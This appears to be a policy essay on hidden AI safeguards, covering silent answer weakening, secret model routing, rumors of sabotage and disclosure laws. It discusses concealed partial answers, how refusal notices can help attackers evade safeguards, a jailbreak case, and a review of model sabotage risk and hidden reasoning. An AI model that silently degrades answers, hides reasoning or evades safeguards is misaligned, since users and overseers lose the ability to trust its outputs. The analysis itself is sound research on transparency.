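People appreciated being given a reason but still disliked the refusal. Compared with a bare refusal, giving a reason raised the transparency rating by about 1.5 points but satisfaction by only about 0.8.

Participants liked the vague partial answer much better. The chatbot stayed on topic but left out specifics, and it never said it was withholding anything. Participants rated this about as transparent as a refusal with a reason, although it was the only one of the four refusals designed to look like cooperation. Zheng and colleagues recommend such answers to combine safety with a good user experience.

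That recommendation is hard to accept without a further test. A deliberately vague answer with no notice is very close to Fable's original safeguard, which users found unacceptable once they knew about it. The participants rated each answer before anyone told them it was deliberately incomplete, so the ratings measure how well the concealment worked. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by telling participants afterward and asking them to rate the chatbot again, or by adding a sentence to the partial answer saying that the chatbot had left out details.

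The assigned purpose made little difference overall, but it mattered for partial answers. These lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points among participants with a harmless purpose and by about 2 points among those with a harmful one, presumably because the latter wanted the missing details. The participants were only playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well they kept to it, so the results are weak evidence about real attackers.

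### Do people notice the notice?

No experiment on notices about routing or fallback seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest is in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which about 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some first saw a label saying it was an AI, some saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, so a short notice can change how people treat what a model tells them.

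In the memory checks, nearly everyone who had seen the AI label remembered it, but only 79 percent of those who had seen the disclosure of intent remembered it. In the control group, 29.5 percent reported seeing a label they had not been shown. They may have inferred it, since almost all of them knew they were talking to a chatbot. Even so, a user's memory of whether a fallback notice appeared is poor evidence either way, and a saved log is much better.

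Richer displays have a different weakness. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found that showing people signals from inside a model helped them judge how its behavior drifted during a conversation. It also warned that a provider could alter the display to make the model look safer. Users who no longer had to trust the provider's claims about the model would still have to trust its display.

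### The same notice for users and attackers

Most of the people in these studies had no strong reason to break the rules. Someone whose Reddit post is removed for being off topic can usually fix it, and an explanation tells them how. But a person who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can't make the request acceptable without giving up the goal, so an explanation mainly hints at what to change to get past the refusal.

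An average can hide this difference. Suppose a safeguard flags 990 ordinary users who mean no harm and 10 determined attackers. If an explanation helps as much as the r/science notice did, about 80 more of the ordinary users will follow the rule. The overall result will look like an improvement even if all ten attackers also learn how to get through. That would be a good result on a forum, where moderators can delete ten bad comments, but it could be a terrible one for a safeguard against biological weapons.

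The Reddit studies therefore can't show that explanations are safe where a single successful attack could do great damage. The Instagram study shows that a motivated group can adapt to a restriction it can see, but not that hiding the restriction would have stopped the group, since people can also notice when nobody finds their posts. None of these experiments measured how much an attacker learns from a notice that names a general category, compared with a bare refusal. A visible safeguard may also flag more harmless requests, as Anthropic warned with Fable.

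### From forums and clinics to developers

None of these experiments studied professional developers, but Kizilcec's learners had put effort into their work and received a disappointing result from an algorithm they couldn't inspect, much like a developer whose request falls back to a weaker model. His finding that a short account of the procedure helps disappointed people probably applies to developers too. Extra data may not harm developers as it did the learners, because developers are used to reading logs and often need the details to fix their own software.

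The Reddit results should also apply to a developer who has broken a rule by accident and can easily comply with it in future. They are less relevant to someone who, like Willison, rejects the rule itself.

The research on policing is a looser analogy. People can't choose a different police force, but a developer who feels unfairly treated can switch providers without breaking any rule. A provider that looked only at violations might conclude that its users had accepted the policy when many had left. The vaccine experiments are also an analogy, but developers can check more of a provider's claims than patients can of claims about a vaccine, so they may catch a misleading reassurance sooner.

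Developers should trust the popularity of vague partial answers less than the other results, because participants in that study only read and rated the answers. A developer might build on such an answer for a week before discovering what the model had left out.

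## What the cases share and what providers should publish

Thirteen stories about hidden controls, dating from the 1970s to November 2026, are documented well enough to compare. In the table, a "full account" means an explanation detailed enough for outsiders to check.

| Story | How much was true | Who found the evidence | First official reply | Time to a full account | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
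| The NSA put a back door in DES (1970s) | False about the tables, but the key was too short | Academic cryptographers | IBM said the NSA wanted secrecy | 17 years after adoption | Open contest for the successor |
| The NSA could predict Dual_EC's numbers (2007) | Almost certainly true | Two Microsoft researchers, then a leak | NIST left the standard unchanged | None | NIST dropped it; allies resisted later NSA ciphers |
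| Apple slowed old iPhones to sell new ones (2017) | Slowdown real, motive not shown | A Reddit user and a benchmark company | Confirmation two days after the charts | 11 months after the update | Cheap battery repairs, settlements, disclosure duties |
| OpenAI weakened GPT-4 to save computation (2023) | Behavior changed, motive not shown | Academic researchers | Denial | None | None measured |
| ChatGPT hid a watermark in odd spaces (April 2025) | Spaces real, probably not a watermark | Rumi Technologies | Denial with a short explanation | None | None measured |
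| Claude reports users to the police (May 2025) | Only in tests that encouraged bold action | Anthropic | Correction of a researcher's post | Already public | None measured |
| Claude had become worse (August 2025) | True, because of three bugs | Users and Anthropic | Confirmation of one bug | 6 weeks after the first bug | None measured |
| ChatGPT secretly switches models (September 2025) | True, though OpenAI had announced a plan | Users, in session data | Confirmation after about 10 hours | None | Protests; some users left |
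| Anthropic weakened Claude Code to save capacity (spring 2026) | It got worse, motive not shown | An AMD director, from logs | Denial of secret weakening | 3 weeks after the complaint | Some cancellations, no count |
| Anthropic might tamper with the military's Claude (2026) | Possible before delivery, no evidence of a plan | Nobody | Denial in court | Still in dispute | Federal agencies stopped buying |
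| Fable 5 silently limits AI research (June 2026) | True | Readers of the system card | Promise of visibility the next day | 2 days after release | Anthropic dropped the hidden design |
| A jailbreak of Fable 5 unlocked dangerous hacking (June 2026) | Jailbreak real, danger disputed | Amazon researchers | Anthropic said it had only verbal evidence | None from the government | Fable unavailable for almost three weeks |
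| Claude sabotages research (November 2026) | Some faults look real, intent not shown | Users | Incomplete denial the next day | None yet | A few developers said they left |

Most of these stories began with something real, although the back door in DES's tables, the reporting of users to the police and probably the watermark didn't exist. People more often got the motive wrong. The cases in the table are well known, and baseless rumors may be forgotten before anyone writes about them, so the table can't show how often such rumors are true.

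The evidence also includes little about lost customers, because no AI provider published a count. The largest recorded effects came from governments, which can cut off a product for everyone at once.

### How the four predictions held up

The slowed iPhones and Claude Code fit the idea that rumors grow when users notice a change that nobody explains. The police story doesn't fit, because no customer had noticed anything. It came from a document that Anthropic had published, as did the story about Fable 5's limits. Disclosure can therefore also start a rumor, especially when it describes something alarming and readers can't tell whether it affects them. A specific explanation was supposed to slow a rumor, but we can't tell whether Anthropic's detailed postmortem in April 2026 did. Some developers still believed the capacity theory afterward, and nobody counted how many had believed it before.

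The cases better support the idea that one real secret makes the next story easier to believe. Delegates cited Dual_EC when they opposed the NSA's later ciphers, and in November 2026 users shared screenshots of the June system card. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, blamed AI developers' distrust of Anthropic largely on the hidden limits in June, though that is one developer's impression. But the police story spread without a comparable secret behind it, so an earlier secret may help a rumor spread but isn't necessary.

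No competitor denied any of these stories, so the table gives little evidence on whether a denial from a critic or competitor persuades more people than the provider's own. The closest case is Breunig, who called the June decision "terrible" but still argued that a proactive model can look like a saboteur. Nobody measured whether he changed any minds. For DES, a published attack that cryptographers could try was better evidence than the Senate committee's assurance, regardless of whom people trusted.

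Experts corrected some errors, including the flawed prime-number test for GPT-4. But experts suspected the tables in DES for well over a decade, and Apple's slowdown did not show in Futuremark's average scores. Nobody measured whether outsiders believed a rumor more readily because experts repeated it.

### What a provider can publish

A provider can start by publishing a complete list of its safeguards and what each one does to an answer. A safeguard might refuse the request, pass it to another model, weaken the answer or leave the model without a skill. Fable 5's launch post listed three new safeguards while its system card listed four, and many journalists later described the fourth wrongly. Anthropic did better with Fable 5.2, because its launch post compared the limited skills to those of Opus 5.5, which users can test. Such a list takes little effort to write, but it shows attackers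 where to probe, and an honest entry can cause outrage. Many people will also never read it, and developers accused Claude of sabotage 15 days after Fable 5.2's launch post appeared.

Users also need a notice each time a safeguard acts, because a developer can't tell from a list whether one affected a particular answer. The notice should appear on the screen and in the data that programs receive, since some benchmark programs missed Fable's fallbacks. ChatGPT's users had no notice and had to find the safety router in technical data. But attackers can also learn from a notice that an attempt failed. Techdirt, a technology blog, makes this objection to European rules that require platforms to explain restrictions, saying the rules force sites to justify themselves to trolls. Naming only the category reveals less, though it still helps someone who tries repeatedly. Limits built in during training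 can only go on the list.

Users also need to know how often a safeguard acts and how often it is wrong. The error rate can mean two quite different things: the share of harmless requests that the safeguard flags, or the share of flags that are mistakes. A provider could truthfully advertise a tiny first number while the second was 60 percent, so it should publish both. To estimate the second, staff have to judge a random sample of flagged requests by hand. If the true share is about 30 percent, an estimate within 3 points either way takes

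n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03² ≈ 900 requests.

A large company can afford that, although reviewers will sometimes misjudge what a request was for. More seriously, an average can mislead the people most affected. Fable's 0.03 percent of traffic could have included 30 percent of the requests at a few organizations, so providers should also publish separate figures for groups such as machine-learning researchers.

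A dated log of changes lets people compare a week of poor performance with what the provider changed that week. The list of changes in Anthropic's revised Fable 5 card even mentions a deleted footnote, but it was little help to people who looked for the original passage in November. Keeping old versions online would have cost almost nothing. However, attackers can use a log to learn when a fix has arrived. Users may also blame a logged change for an ordinary bad afternoon, so each entry should include the size of the effect the provider measured.

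A provider can also promise never to do certain things, such as switching models without notice or lowering quality when its servers are busy. Anthropic has said that it never lowers quality for that reason, and Arbus's statement about serving time also came close to a promise. But a post on X is a poor place for a promise, because readers can't tell how long it lasts or who may change it. Firm promises also leave the provider less room to act in an emergency, and outsiders can't verify most of them. Outsiders will also wonder about anything the provider hasn't promised. Still, a written promise gives employees something definite to report if the company breaks it.

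After a failure, a provider can publish a postmortem that separates what went wrong from the motive people suspect. Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code did this well, though it would have been more useful if it had also addressed the early drop in one engineer's figures. Lawyers may advise against admitting fault, and people may take an admission as proof of more than the company admitted, as many did with Apple's. But silence wouldn't have kept the slowdown secret, because Poole's charts were public before Apple said anything.

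People whose requests the safeguard wrongly flags need a way to appeal. OpenAI let Codex users verify their identity to get the newer model back, although one subscriber said the rerouting returned anyway. If 6,000 people a day are wrongly flagged, 2 percent of them appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, the provider needs 20 staff hours a day. Attackers can appeal too, and a decision next week is little help to someone who needs an answer now. But the provider could learn from successful appeals where its classifier fails.

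### What can stay private

Providers can publish this information without revealing which features a classifier looks for or the threshold at which it acts. An attacker who knew both could write prompts that score just below the threshold, and the provider could not fix the leak by changing a key, as it could with encryption. If those details stay private, someone outside the company should be able to check the published figures against them.

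METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows how this could work. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk that its models would sabotage work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw the full and redacted versions, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concludes that the redactions were small, that the public version marked each one, and that misuse risks or commercial interests justified them. METR considered only two withheld items material to its assessment, and thought Anthropic was right to withhold both: estimates of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

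METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. The first was that the model "did not undergo any training or modification aimed at silently reducing" certain dangerous capabilities, including those for AI research. METR wanted to avoid underestimating the model, but an answer to the same question would also have helped Fable's users in June 2026.

The questions exposed at least one mistake. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide some of its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

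The review also had limits. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, and had interviewed only one employee to check them by the time it published. It couldn't directly verify the estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, though it changed nothing. The review covered what a model might do on its own, not safeguards that act on users. To check those safeguards, a reviewer would need the flagging records, the history of the thresholds and a random sample of flagged requests, though the sample would raise privacy problems. The reviewer could then publish a short statement on whether the provider's figures match its records.

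### Published prompts and disclosure laws

Some companies already publish part of what users would need. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's chat site. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Published prompts are useful because anyone can compare two versions line by line. But outsiders can't learn about classifiers or training from them, and can't be sure the published text is all the model receives.

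The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to notify individual users. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a service restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give reasons by the day the restriction begins. It must state the restriction, the facts and rule it relied on, whether software was involved and how the user can challenge the decision. The article exempts deceptive commercial spam but has no general exception for security.

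A Dutch case shows how strictly a court can read this. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a privacy activist with a paid account on X, shared an article criticizing an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post as possible abuse material and restricted his account. His account disappeared from search suggestions, and his posts no longer reached people who didn't follow him. He learned of the restriction from other users. X answered his complaint with an automatic message, and its lawyers didn't confirm the restriction or admit that the post had broken no rule until January 2024.

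The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X's messages fell short of Article 17, partly because none of them told Mekić how to challenge the decision. X argued that such notices would be disproportionate, but the court replied that X had not supported this claim and that a large platform should make more effort, not less. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) adds that platforms must send the notice unprompted, not after repeated requests. Leerssen agrees that explanations can be costly and can help spammers, but considers these problems mostly theoretical while platforms explain so little.

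Mekić also won $1.87 in damages for breach of contract. X's terms allowed it to change paid services at any time, with or without notice, and the court held that this clause was unfair to consumers. A subscriber who pays for a choice of AI models might make a similar argument about being secretly switched between them. That argument would be stronger than the one Lex made against ChatGPT's router, but Mekić's was a single small-claims case about a different kind of service.

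Some AI users would find it harder to prove their case than Mekić did. Anyone could search for his account and see that it was missing, but Leerssen points out that a platform can also show posts to fewer people in ways that are difficult to detect. ChatGPT's switches resembled the missing account, because the data included the new model's name. Fable's weakened answers were more like the posts quietly shown to fewer people.

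It is unclear whether Article 17 covers chatbots. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. The paper acknowledges that scholars disagree even about how to classify search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, but the status of ordinary chat without a web search remains open.

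Even for a hosting service, Article 17 covers only certain restrictions. It clearly covers suspending an account. It is unclear whether sending a request to a weaker model counts as suspending part of the service. Leaving a skill out during training probably wouldn't count, since it isn't a response to anything a particular user wrote.

European data protection law also lets people get an explanation if they ask for one. In a parallel case, a Dutch court ordered X to explain the automated decision about Mekić, including any "reputation scores," or pay €4,000 per day of delay, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On April 14, 2026, an appeal court again ordered extensive access to his data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the court rejected X's general appeals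 to confidentiality but let it withhold the exact times of automated actions. The exact times could have shown bot operators how quickly X's systems react, and knowing the day was enough for the user. AI providers could likewise disclose that a safeguard acted and withhold the details that would help someone evade it.

American state laws deal with models in general, not individual requests. California's SB 53, partly codified in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the report must include "any generally applicable restrictions" on the model's uses. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so any promise they make in it about managing catastrophic risks has legal force. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such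 risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes nearly the same publication duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The public won't see these reports, though yearly summaries will begin in 2028. Users can't sue under the act.

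None of these laws clearly requires an AI provider to tell a user that a safeguard affected a particular request. The European rule comes closest, if it applies. Anthropic's original design for Fable 5 probably complied with the California section, because the company had described the restriction in the system card.

### Watching from outside

When providers don't announce changes, outsiders can still look for them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that runs the same test every two weeks. It prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, and records the refusals. The passages are neutral, so a refusal probably reflects the topic. The test set has 3,121 texts in both English and Chinese.

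The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the time. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. The system also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing passages about medication abortion while Texas was passing a law on the subject. Dai and colleagues are wise to treat these coincidences as leads for further research, because a chart that lines up refusals with the news could easily start a rumor.

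This method works because refusals are easy to count. To detect a modest drop in answer quality, a monitor would have to grade thousands of answers. It would also have to send the kind of request that triggers the safeguard, without knowing exactly which requests do. Outside monitoring can therefore check a published list of refusals much better than it can rule out secret degradation.

### A sample entry

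Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day and wants to limit help with building frontier models. It could publish an entry for either of two designs. All figures are invented.

| | Narrow and hidden | Broader and visible |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Weaker answer | Another model answers |
| Notice | None | Every time, with the category |
| Requests flagged per day | 3,000 (0.03%) | 10,000 (0.1%) |
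| Correct flags | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| Wrong flags | 900 (30% of flags) | 6,000 (60% of flags) |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.009% | 0.06% |
| Latest change | March 1: introduced | March 15: replaced the hidden version |
| Commitment | No effect on other topics | No switch without a notice |
| Appeal | Only on suspicion | Link in the notice |
| Kept private | Features and threshold | Features and threshold |

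If each wrong flag affects a different person, the hidden safeguard harms 900 people a day and the visible one harms 6,000. The 6,000 know what happened and can rephrase the request, appeal or use another model. If that takes them five minutes each on average, they lose 500 hours a day in total. The 900 would lose about as much time if they lost 33 minutes each on average. Many would lose nothing, because the weaker answer was good enough. But if 13 of them each spent a 40-hour week building on a bad answer, the hidden safeguard would waste more time than the visible one.

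Someone who never comes near frontier research is slightly better off with the hidden design, as long as they don't worry about it. A machine-learning researcher is probably better off with the visible design, because although they will run into it more often, they can trust an answer that arrives without a notice. Being able to trust such answers also removes the reason for suspicion among people the safeguard never affected.

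It is less certain which design is better at stopping misuse. The visible design catches 4,000 forbidden requests and the hidden design catches 2,100, but a person who rewords a request ten times may be counted ten times and then succeed. The hidden design makes it harder for that person to know when to try again. This is a serious argument for hiding safeguards if one success could cause a catastrophe, although Anthropic chose visible safeguards for biology from the start. The visible design seems better for AI research, where the harm is more gradual.

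### Answering a rumor as it spreads

A provider often doesn't know at first whether a rumor is true, but it can immediately say which reports it has seen, what it is checking, where users can send examples and when it will post again. It should also mention any relevant safeguard it already knows about, including one it has since removed. Otherwise someone else will find an old document describing the safeguard and present it as a discovery.

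A quick denial is risky even if its writer is honest. Anthropic's first answer to METR about its own training needed correcting, even though it was a written reply to a careful reviewer. A spokesperson answering a viral post has less time and may know only what the company intended. Saying "we have not ordered this" is safer than saying "this isn't happening," as long as the company has checked that it gave no such order and admits that it hasn't checked whether it is happening anyway.

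If a story is partly true, the reply should begin with the true part, because readers who have experienced the fault will stop listening to a reply that seems to deny it. The reply can then say what is false and what remains unknown, treating the effect, the cause and the intention separately. It should state any condition in the same sentence as the finding. It can also name the rumor, since naming it did no measurable harm in Berinsky's experiment.

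Arbus's first reply to the sabotage claim left out June. Pearl reports that he and Schirano then continued in private, so for two days other users had only the incomplete version. A fuller reply on November 25 could have read like this:

> In June we silently limited some AI research requests on Fable 5. That was a mistake, and we have since made those limits visible. Fable 5.2 is deliberately weaker at some research skills, such as kernel work, and our launch post lists them. We did not train Claude to sabotage anyone's work. We don't yet know what caused the failures people are describing. Please send us session IDs. On Friday we will post what we have found.

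Everything in it was public or known to Anthropic by then, apart from the promise to report back. The company would have to keep that promise even if it found nothing, and say how many sessions it had examined and which faults its search could have missed. The effect of Berinsky's corrections faded within a week, so the company should also put the answer on a permanent page and link to it whenever the story returns.
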